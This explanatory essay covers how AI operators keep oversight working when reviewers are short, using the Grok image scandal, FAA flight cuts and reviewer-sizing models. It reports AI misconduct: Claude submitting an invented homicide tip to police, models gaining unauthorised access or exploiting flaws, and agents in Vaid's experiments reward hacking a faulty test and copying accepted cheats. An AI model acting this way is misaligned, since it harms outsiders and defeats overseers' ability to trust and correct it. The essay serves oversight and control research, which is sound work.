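On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter photos of real people with Grok. Users could ask it to remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini, and Grok posted the results on X. The company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, 11 days after the release, and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, after 16 days, according to Newswav, a news aggregator. Even then, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

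The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the first 11 days and, with the help of AI, classified 65% of the sample as sexualised. The New York Times also analysed a large set of Grok's images, using AI models to identify sexualised images of women, and human reviewers checked a selection. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported both analyses.

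| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 11 days | 9 days |
| Images counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million |
| Average per day | 273,000 | 200,000 |

The two estimates are compatible, since the newspaper counted only women. With a sample of 20,000 images, chance could change the 3.0 million total by only about 1% either way, but a different definition of "sexualised" could change it much more. The centre's estimate that 23,000 of the images showed children is less precise, because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It can also be hard to judge someone's age from a picture.

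These are totals of images rather than victims, and one person may appear in many images. Grok can also generate realistic images of people who don't exist, which would be included in the totals. The estimates don't include how many people saw each image, so they can't be compared with prevalence on other platforms.

The published estimates also don't include how many people worked on safety at xAI. The staff numbers that X gave Australia's regulator date from May 2023, before Grok existed. More reviewers might have helped, and the number needed was feasible. Grok made about 418,000 images a day, and a reviewer checking 100 an hour could check 800 in an eight-hour day. Checking every image once would have taken about 520 people working every day, or fewer if software had sorted the images first.

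But X could have refused requests to undress people from the start, as it tried to do on 14 January, and that was a more obvious missing safeguard than reviewers. Management's decisions also explain the delay better than a backlog does, because the company could limit the feature without reviewing any images. Assuming Grok made images at a steady rate, switching the feature off after two days would have prevented about 2.5 million of the 3.0 million sexualised images made in the period.

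Limiting the feature to paying users was a weak first step. It reduced the number of people who could make such images, but anyone willing to pay still could. SpaceDaily reported that the large number of fake images led several countries to ban Grok.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m.

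The company instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It did not rule out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

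The tip did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police website's spam filter stopped it, not any check at Anthropic. A more convincing tip might have passed the filter and taken up detectives' time for weeks before the company noticed.

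Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which models exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server or accessed paywalled data. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. The company judged that all these actions had "minimal real-world impact" and saw most of them as a form of persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

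No team at Anthropic is known to have shrunk before these events. The company lacked a check that would notice such an action when it happened. It had been strengthening its monitoring since finding more serious incidents in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the false tip, because the model was supposed to be on the web and filled in an ordinary form.

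*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that AI can also search more old records than human reviewers could practically read. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, found three break-ins. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other incidents as serious as the first four. One person reading 100 transcripts an hour would need about 46 years of full-time work to review the 9.2 million.

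The January break-in went unnoticed until August. Storing every transcript made it possible to find the break-in eventually, but nobody was checking the right ones when it happened.

By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It had also moved some tests offline, stopped others and begun moving its internal agents to a central system with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models, though it acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough. When Anthropic tested new software on the described cases, it blocked them all. A tool built after an incident should at least be able to stop that incident, and the result doesn't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight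 lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### When agents copy a cheat

In all three cases, harmful actions went unchecked, and a missed violation could also encourage more. Facebook's deletions reduced later rule-breaking among people. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each a single session of a model that works on a task with tools and submits the result.

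Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code for particular test inputs or tamper with the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer the test expected. This cheating is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

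When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16, whose members could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, one of which was faulty, so it functioned like an overseer who misses the violation. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

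The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. These were live teams, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would have made agents more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by choosing how many accepted cheats each agent would see.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
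| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat had a large effect on each of these models. About 13 of 15 GPT-4.1 agents would cheat after seeing one, compared with one or two if they had seen none. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the behaviour is not inevitable.

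The label explains part of the effect, since agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. Even accurate review did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, whereas Facebook's deletions removed the comment from view. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

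Timely warnings helped more. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when an honest agent posted one message pointing out the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two messages. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Reviewers who catch a violation late may therefore find it much harder to contain, even if they explain clearly what was wrong.

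Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network and did not label any work as accepted. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Cheating carried over to a second problem mainly within the same conversation. There, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

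This is good evidence that one missed violation can lead to others among agents that share their work, at least for some models and on the same task. It doesn't show that a single violation would corrupt all of a company's agents. All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass honestly, which made cheating more tempting than in most work. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

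### How overseeing AI differs from overseeing users

A post does more harm as more people see it, so a platform can often reduce the harm even by acting late. Deleting one of Grok's images after an hour, for example, still helps. But when an AI agent submits a form, runs a command or stops in front of an ambulance, much of the harm can happen immediately, and deleting the record a day later doesn't prevent it. Oversight therefore has to come before such actions, as with Anthropic's classifier, or soon enough afterwards to reverse them.

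AI also works faster than the people who check it. Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute for 11 days, a pace that would normally require many users. Companies can use the same speed for oversight, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows, but only if they know what to look for and trust the AI reading the transcripts.

Users differ, so most do not break the same rule at the same time, although a war or an election can produce a surge. Copies of a model, however, share the same training and often the same instructions. Waymo's cars all encountered dark traffic signals on the same day and followed the same rule about asking for help. If an instruction fails to mention web forms, every copy that receives it has the same gap. Vaid's agents became even more alike by reading each other's work. An operator who plans for the average number of problems will therefore have too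 few reviewers when many copies go wrong at once.

This similarity also makes repairs easier. Waymo could send one update to its whole fleet, while a platform that changes its rules must persuade or punish millions of people one by one. An operator can also start a fresh agent without the old conversation, which removed most of the carry-over in Vaid's experiments, but a platform can't erase what its users have learned about weak enforcement.

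The largest difference is that an operator can usually pause an AI system. While its reviewers were away in 2020, Facebook could not stop its users from posting without closing the site. Waymo paused its service during the power cut, and Anthropic cut off its evaluations from the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents acted against real people in an incident it reported in August 2026. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

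A pause helps only if the operator notices the problem, is willing to stop and can stop every version of the system. Anthropic could have ended its test in July but didn't know about the tip until late September. X knew about Grok's images within days, yet took 11 days to impose its first limit, and its restrictions reportedly didn't cover the separate app. Stopping can also cause harm. Waymo's cars had already stopped when they blocked the firefighters, and the company had to find them somewhere to park.

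## How oversight of AI can work with reduced capacity

When an operator's people and software can no longer check everything they should, its most drastic option is to pause the AI system entirely. The operator can instead fail open, letting unchecked outputs and actions through, or fail closed, blocking them, perhaps until someone is free to check them. It can triage cases, choosing which to check, but it must still fail open or closed for the rest. It can slow the system so that there is less to check. Or it can narrow what the system may do, for example by turning off payments while letting an AI agent keep searching and drafting.

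### A service that loses half its reviewers

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day for its customers, such as sending emails, editing files and paying bills. Software flags 20,000 of these actions as risky, and 200 of those would do harm. Reviewers normally check all 20,000 before the agents may proceed, and they block the 200 harmful ones. One day, there are only enough reviewers to check 10,000.

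If the service checks a random half of the flagged actions and fails open for the others, 100 harmful actions go through. If it fails closed, it stops those 100 but also blocks 9,900 harmless actions. Triage does much better than random checking if the service has a good risk score. If the top-ranked half contains 90% of the harmful actions, reviewers who check that half will stop 180, and 20 will go through.

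Halving the service would leave 10,000 flagged actions a day, which the remaining reviewers could check in full, but customers would lose half their use. Turning off only certain types of action would take less from customers if the flags are concentrated in those types. For example, if payments make up 5% of all actions but half of the flagged ones, turning payments off would also leave 10,000 flagged actions a day, and customers would keep 95% of their use.

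| Response | Flagged harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check a random half, fail open for the rest | 100 | 0 |
| Check a random half, fail closed for the rest | 0 | 9,900 |
| Check the top-ranked half, fail open for the rest | 20 | 0 |
| Halve the service | 0 | About 500,000 |
| Turn off payments | 0 | About 50,000 |

On these figures, failing closed looks better than slowing the service, because it prevents the same harm with a fiftieth of the disruption. But the figures are based on reviewers making no mistakes, and they exclude harm that the software never flags. If 50 unflagged actions a day do harm, halving the service would prevent about 25 of them, while failing closed would prevent none. Slowing the service also makes sense when stopping an action halfway is dangerous, or when customers can do the task a day later.

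### How good the ranking has to be

The case for triage depends on the risk score. Let $m$ be the number of harmful actions among the 10,000 that nobody checks, $H$ the damage from letting one of them through, and $B$ the damage from blocking a harmless one. Failing closed for the unchecked half does less damage than failing open if

$$mH > (10{,}000 - m)B, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{H}{B} > \frac{10{,}000 - m}{m}$$

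| Share of harmful actions in the top-ranked half | Harmful actions that pass under triage | Failing closed is better if a missed harm is worse than a wrongful block by a factor of more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20 | 499 |
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100 | 99 |
| 30% (misleading) | 140 | 70 |

Letting a spam email through might be ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one, so the service should fail open for emails even if its score is useless. A transfer that empties someone's savings account might be thousands of times worse than a delayed payment, so the service should fail closed for large transfers even if its score is good. For harms in between, the right choice depends on how good the score is. If letting the harm through is 200 times as bad as blocking something harmless, for instance, triage that fails open is better with the 90% score, and failing closed is better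 with the other two.

The score could well be misleading. People who want to misuse the service may learn which requests the software ranks as safe, or a new kind of harm may be unlike anything in its training data. Triage would then let through more harmful actions than random checks would, and the reviewers would not notice because they would see only the top half of the ranking.

The service can guard against this by using a small share of its checks on a random sample of the low-ranked actions. With 500 of these checks a day, reviewers would find about one harmful action daily if the score were good and about five if it were useless. One day's count could mislead them, but a week's total would be around 7 or around 35, which are easy to tell apart. To free up the 500 checks, the service would skip the lowest-ranked actions in the top half, where reviewers should find little harm anyway.

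### Which response suits which kind of check

When a safety check stops working, a service can either block the outputs it would have checked (fail closed) or release them unchecked (fail open). The choice depends mainly on how severe the harm could be and whether anybody could undo it. It is clearest for a live output filter, which checks a chatbot's text or images before the user sees them. A user who gets a wrongful refusal can usually try again later, but nobody can reliably recall a sexualised image of a real person once it has spread. If the filter for such images breaks, the service should therefore fail closed. It can do this narrowly, by refusing to edit photos of people while still drawing landscapes. If a filter for mild rudeness breaks, the service can fail open because the potential harm is minor.

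An operator can decide which agent actions need approval by how hard they are to reverse. An agent may edit a file without approval if the service keeps the earlier version, and somebody can review the change afterwards. Payments, permanent deletions and messages to strangers should wait for approval. The type of tool is a poor guide to which actions need approval. Claude submitted its false tip to the Philadelphia police through an ordinary web form, which seems like a harmless tool.

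Waiting can also be dangerous, as when Waymo's cars stopped in traffic to request confirmation. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database unusable. Operators therefore need to decide where the agent can safely stop before it starts a task, and to get approval for the whole step if it can't safely stop partway through.

Reviewers who read logs after the event can't block anything, so when they are short of capacity they can either triage the logs or read them late. Delay is tolerable as long as the logs survive, as Anthropic's late discovery of its January 2026 break-in showed. An operator that deletes logs after 30 days should stop deleting them when reviewers fall behind. A long backlog is also a reason to slow the system or limit what it does, since nobody knows what it has been doing recently.

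When a user appeals, the operator has already acted and must decide how to treat the user until someone can review the case. If the alleged violation is mild, the operator can restore the account in the meantime. If it involves fraud or child abuse, the ban should stay, but the appeal should go near the front of the queue because a mistaken ban does so much damage. Operators can also soften penalties in advance, as YouTube did in 2020 when it withheld strikes for most content removed without human review.

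Incident response, the work of stopping a fault and warning the people it affects, is the worst place to cut capacity, because every hour of delay prolongs any harm under way. If responders are missing, the operator should move reviewers from other work, and pause the riskiest functions if that isn't enough.

### A plan with stages

An operator that first weighs these options during a shortage will do so in a hurry, perhaps without the people who know the system best. It can instead prepare for graceful degradation, in which a system loses functions in planned steps, starting with the least important. Below is an example plan for the agent service. Its thresholds are invented, and a real operator would replace them with its own.

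| Share of normal flagged actions that reviewers can check in time | Response | Who may start it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90–100% | Normal service, with triage for any excess | Nobody needs to |
| 60–90% | Triage; let low-ranked reversible actions through and log them; hold irreversible ones | The reviewers' shift leader |
| 30–60% | Also turn off the functions that cause the most flags for the least use; accept no new customers | The head of oversight, without asking product managers |
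| Below 30%, or no incident responder on duty | Bring running tasks to a safe stop, then pause | The head of oversight or the engineer on call |

Headcount would be a poor trigger for reduced-capacity measures because a team can become too small without losing anyone, as Waymo's did when requests multiplied. The share of flagged actions that reviewers can check in time would be a better trigger because it falls both when reviewers leave and when demand surges. It reflects a surge, however, only if the operator raises its figure for normal demand when the surge is likely to last.

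Oversight capacity also depends on accuracy. If reviewers rush through all 20,000 checks and miss half of the harmful actions, 100 get through, the same number as if half the reviewers were absent and the rest checked at random. To detect this, the operator can mix test cases with known answers into the queue and treat a drop in accuracy as a drop in capacity. The same test works for AI reviewers, since a faulty update may make them much less accurate without slowing them down.

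Junior staff need the authority to start the early stages because they see the queue first, and an hour of unnecessary triage does little harm. Ending a stage should be harder than starting one, because a sales director under pressure has a strong incentive to conclude that the shortage is over.

Five safeguards should stay in place at every stage: checks for the most severe harms, logs, the means of stopping the system, random samples that measure missed harm, and a way for outsiders to reach somebody who can act. The random samples are the most tempting to cut because they prevent no immediate harm. Facebook stopped labelling samples in spring 2020, when even a small sample would have been far better than none.

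Before returning to normal, the service should compare its review capacity with the number of actions that would be flagged at full service, and wait until capacity has stayed above the threshold for some days. It can then restore functions one at a time. At half capacity, the plan tells the service to turn off payments, which lets reviewers check every remaining flagged action. If the service treated this as a recovery and turned payments back on, it would immediately be short of reviewers again.

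After the shortage ends, somebody has to examine what got through. If triage fails open for ten days, the service would let through 100,000 flagged actions unchecked, about 200 of them harmful. Reviewers could first look at the actions that are hard to reverse and a random sample of the others. They could use AI to search the rest, as Anthropic did with its transcripts.

### Fewer flights for fewer controllers

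In November 2025, the US government limited air travel because too few people were available to oversee it. Air traffic controllers had worked without pay since 3 October, after Congress failed to approve funding. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, explained in its *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) that unpredictable absences were causing fatigue and increasing risk. It ordered airlines to reduce scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 busy airports. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025) called the order unprecedented.

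An overloaded controller can't keep a plane waiting in the air for long, so the FAA had to reduce the number of flights before take-off. It planned to increase the cut in steps from 4% to 10% within a week, but the cut never went above 6% because staffing began to recover, according to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025). The next table compares the cuts with the number of staffing triggers, which are alerts that a facility has fewer controllers than it needs. The counts come from the FAA (2025) and Travel Weekly's *FAA lifts emergency flight reduction order*.

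| Date in November 2025 | Cut in the original plan | Cut in force | Staffing triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4% | 4% | 81 (a record) |
| 11 | 6% | 6% | 11 |
| 12 | 6% | 6% | 13 |
| 14 | 10% | 6% | 6 |
| 15 | 10% | 3% | 8 |
| 16 | 10% | 3% | 1 |
| 17 | 10% | None | |

The FAA also reduced controllers' duties. Short-staffed facilities could stop handling practice approaches and parachute flights, and could stop giving radar help to pilots flying by sight. The FAA allowed commercial space launches only at night. Losing these less important services left controllers more time to keep airliners apart. When the FAA (2025) lowered the required cut to 6%, it kept these restrictions in place.

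Much of the order dealt with how the cuts would be shared. Large airlines sell seats on flights that smaller regional companies operate, and they might have met their targets by cancelling mostly those flights. The FAA therefore limited the cut for any one operator to 15% and told airlines to spread cancellations evenly through the day. An AI company that slows its service faces a similar temptation to drop the languages or customers that bring in the least money.

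Passengers faced heavy disruption. Airlines were cancelling more than 1,000 flights a day late in the second week, compared with 42 by 10 a.m. on the day the order ended, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Ends Mandatory Flight Cuts* (2025). The second figure covers only part of a day, and some of the earlier cancellations may have had other causes.

It is impossible to tell whether the cuts prevented an accident. The FAA reported a correlation between staffing and stress on the system, but Travel Weekly noted that the Department of Transportation (DOT) did not provide data. The drop in staffing triggers isn't evidence that the policy worked either, because the count depends mainly on how many controllers come to work. Triggers had fallen from 81 to 11 by 11 November, when the cut had only just reached 6%.

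It was still sensible to act on the count. DOT's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Freeze* (2025) described low staffing triggers as "a leading indicator for key safety trends". Serious accidents are rare, so an agency that waited for them to show a trend would act far too late. An AI operator faces the same problem with rare, severe harms, and should set its thresholds by how much capacity it has lost instead of waiting for damage.

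The FAA's plan is a weak model in one respect, because its stages followed the calendar. Officials had to rewrite the order twice within a week as staffing changed. The plan also came five weeks after controllers had last worked with pay. Airlines needed some notice to rebook passengers, but an operator of AI agents can slow the whole fleet within minutes, so the operator can tie each stage to measured oversight capacity.

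### What laws and companies require

EU law addresses the oversight of platforms and of AI systems separately, and it doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers for either. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must publish twice a year how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training. These platforms must also reduce the serious risks their services create, and the Act lists adjusting their moderation resources as one way to do so. The disclosures let outsiders see staff cuts, but only after a delay, since a platform that dismissed half its reviewers just after one report might not have to publish the new number for six months or more.

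The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. Companies must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that someone who must check 1,000 decisions an hour lacks that support, but the Act sets no limit on workload. Its list of high-risk uses leaves out content moderation and many ordinary agent services.

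These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models on 14 September 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Under the code, the models would never resist correction or shutdown and would treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). An agent that bypassed a delayed approval would therefore have failed even if it finished its task.

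The draft also covers agents that start other agents. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that each sub-agent must work under limits at least as strict as those on the agent that started it, and must obey shutdown instructions. Without this, an operator could pause an agent while its sub-agents kept running. Microsoft invited comments on the draft for six weeks and plans to use the final version to guide its models from 2027.

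These commitments concern how models behave, but even if a model always accepts shutdown, someone must be on duty to order it. Microsoft's customers carry part of that responsibility. Microsoft already requires companies that build applications on its AI services to implement technical and operational safeguards, including for applications that act on their own.

### Objections

A staged plan costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because engineers have to build a switch for each function and reviewers have to spend time on samples and test cases. The cost needn't be large. In the example, 500 sample checks a day come to 2.5% of normal review work, and the switches are also useful whenever a function develops a fault. A small company may still find the plan too expensive, and might do better with a single rule that pauses all irreversible actions when reviewers are missing.

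Lost service is a harder objection to answer, because people can come to depend on an AI system as they do on a flight. Someone who relies on an agent to order medicine could suffer more from a pause than from a slightly higher risk of error. This is a good reason to narrow what AI systems may do rather than slow them down, and to exempt essential uses, but it is a weaker reason to fail open and let them run unchecked. Customers accept some risk in return for the service, but the damage often falls on other people, such as the San Francisco firefighters who found a driverless car in their way.

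Failing closed also treats many innocent people badly, as YouTube's wrongful removals did in 2020. In the example, it blocks 99 harmless actions for each harmful one. An operator can make this less unfair by holding actions instead of refusing them, telling users why, and not penalizing them. But a service that holds 10,000 actions a day has 100,000 waiting after ten days, and the service in the example has no spare capacity to clear them when its reviewers return. Holding is therefore practical only for the small group of actions whose harm would be far worse than a delay. Customers should be able to withdraw a held request and do the task themselves.

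Even then, the delays may be uneven. If the software flags requests in Arabic twice as often as requests in English, Arabic speakers will wait twice as often. Sampling by language would reveal the problem but wouldn't solve it during the shortage.

Commercial pressure could defeat the plan. Managers lose revenue at every stage, and their competitors may not slow down. X was slow to limit Grok's image feature even though the problem was obvious. Written thresholds help somewhat, especially if anyone who overrides one must sign a record that the board will read.

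The FAA had much stronger means of enforcement. It could fine a large airline up to $75,000 for each flight above the limit. A plane carrying 150 passengers who paid $300 each brings in $45,000, so at the maximum fine, breaking the order would lose money. Airlines can also lose valuable take-off and landing rights if they don't use them, and the FAA removed this reason to resist by counting the cancelled flights as flown. Every airline at the 40 airports faced the same percentage cut, so none could gain by ignoring it.

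An AI company that slows down alone has no such protection, and it can rewrite its plan when the plan becomes expensive. Until a regulator or a large customer can penalise the company for overriding its thresholds, they will stay in force only as long as management chooses to keep them.

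## How much oversight capacity to hold in reserve

A staged plan limits the damage of a shortage, but at the expense of cutting service or letting more actions through unchecked. Reserve capacity, which is oversight beyond normal need, makes shortages rarer. An operator has to decide how much of it is worth paying for, since it costs money even on days when it isn't needed.

### A sizing rule

An operator can't save today's unused reviewing hours for tomorrow. A newspaper seller has the same problem with unsold copies, and the standard solution is called the newsvendor model. Let $D$ be the hours of review that a day requires, $Q$ the hours available, $c$ the cost of one more hour, and $h$ the harm that this hour would prevent on a day that needed it. The extra hour costs $c$ every day but prevents harm only when demand exceeds $Q$. The operator should therefore add hours until

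$$P(D > Q) = \frac{c}{h}$$

Suppose a reviewer-hour costs $40, and each uncovered hour of work leads to $800 of harm. Dividing 40 by 800 gives 5%, so the operator should accept a shortage on one day in 20. If daily demand follows a bell curve with an average of 1,000 hours and a standard deviation of 150, it exceeds about 1,247 hours on 5% of days.

The reserve is then 247 hours, which cost about $9,900 a day. On an average day, they would reduce the harm caused by uncovered work from about $48,000 to about $2,500. The rule treats each day separately, so an operator whose backlogs carry over would need somewhat more.

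### The price of harm

The operator knows what reviewers cost, but the harm figure is usually a guess. The next table changes only the harm figure.

| Harm per uncovered hour | Acceptable chance of a shortage | Hours to hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $80 | 50% | 1,000 |
| $200 | 20% | 1,126 |
| $800 | 5% | 1,247 |
| $8,000 | 0.5% | 1,386 |
| $80,000 | 0.05% | 1,494 |

Guessing too low costs much more than guessing too high. If the true figure is $800 and the operator assumes $80, it holds no reserve and loses about $35,500 a day compared with the best choice. If it assumes $8,000, it pays for 139 hours too many, but its net loss is only about $3,300 a day. An unsure operator should therefore lean towards the higher figure.

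The right figure is the harm prevented by the last hour added, which can be far below the average. In the earlier example of an AI agent service, the lower-ranked half of flagged actions contained only 10% of the harmful ones, so an hour spent on that half prevents a fifth as much harm as an average hour. If an average hour is worth $800, those hours are worth $160 each, and the operator needs only 1,101 hours. Good triage can replace more than half of the reserve, as long as the ranking stays accurate.

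Some harms, such as the spread of child abuse images, are hard to price. An operator can instead choose an acceptable chance of a shortage and work out the value this places on an uncovered hour. Accepting a shortage on one day in 1,000 means holding 1,464 hours and valuing an uncovered hour at $40,000. If managers think that value is absurdly high or low, they can change the target.

### Surges far outside the normal range

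Demand for moderation doesn't always follow a bell curve. Bluesky, a social network that opened to the public in February 2024, grew from 2.9 million users to 25.9 million that year. Users filed 6.48 million reports, about 18 times as many as in 2023, according to the *Bluesky 2024 Moderation Report* (Rodericks, 2025). Until late August, moderators handled most reports within 40 minutes. Then a wave of new users from Brazil pushed reports as high as 50,000 a day, and Bluesky had its first backlog of the year.

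That peak was almost three times the year's average of 17,700 reports a day. In the sizing example, a similar peak would need about 2,800 hours, which is 12 standard deviations above the average. If demand followed a bell curve, a peak that high would be practically impossible. User numbers would also have been a poor guide, because reports grew twice as fast as the user base.

Bluesky enlarged its Portuguese-language team, hired outside contractors for the first time and added automated tools for high-risk areas such as child safety. It eventually had about 100 moderators. At 50,000 reports a day, each moderator would have had to handle 500 a day, even with no days off, so hiring alone could hardly have kept up. In December, software began to process some impersonation reports within seconds, though it made mistakes. Appeals against content labels were still running late in January 2025.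 Bluesky gave no estimate of how common harmful content was, so it isn't clear how much more of it people saw.

People who fix security flaws in software faced a longer surge in 2026, as AI made flaws much easier to find. More than 100,000 flaws had been catalogued that year by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that the count was running 46% above the original forecast and gave a revised mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000 flaws for the year. With seven weeks of the year left, the actual count was already about 50% higher than the revised forecast.

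Reports of possible software flaws came in faster than people could deal with them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had used its Claude models to find 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The company had reported 5,087 flaws, some without outside review, to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. The maintainers had released fixes for 629 of those, about one in eight.

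VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them added in two months when Anthropic's findings grew by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has an interest in the debate. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher number covers all fixes that maintainers have released. Many reports were recent, and fixes take time, so neither number shows how many flaws will stay open.

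Curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, was one of the projects that received these reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a single email from Anthropic that listed 45 vulnerabilities. Nine days later, Stenberg, who leads the project, considered five confirmed and almost all the rest ordinary bugs. Each report takes hours to days to assess, according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). For part of October, about 10 new reports arrived every day. At four hours each, assessing them would have kept five people busy full-time.

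### How dangerous the extra reports were

Attackers used only a small share of the new flaws. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the number of published flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose only 10%. That left the exploited share at 1.4%, and it was about the same in November. Flaws found with AI help were no more likely to be exploited than others, with 14 of 1,061 exploited.

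This supports triage, because a defender who can pick out the dangerous flaws needs far less extra capacity than fixing every flaw would take. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tells federal agencies to consider whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw.

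But a steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year and, according to KIberblick, 1,363 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate more than doubled after June. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reports that CISA's list of exploited flaws also grew faster than in 2025, with 324 additions by 27 November. Garrity cautions that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so the share for 2026 could still rise.

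### Why independence matters more than size

A larger reserve doesn't help if the event that removes the regular reviewers also removes the reserve. Suppose two pools of reviewers could each handle all the work alone, and each fails on 5% of days. If their failures are unrelated, both fail on 0.25% of days, or about one day a year. If they always fail together because they depend on the same building, vendor, AI model or law, that rises to 5% of days, or about 18 days a year, the same as with one pool.

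Even a fairly rare shared cause can account for most of the days when both pools fail. If it stops both pools on 1% of days and their other failures are unrelated, both fail on about 1.2% of days, nearly five times as often as independent pools would. Adding a third pool exposed to the same cause would still leave all three failing on about 1.0% of days. Protecting the two existing pools from the shared cause would reduce joint failures to less than 0.2% of days without hiring anyone.

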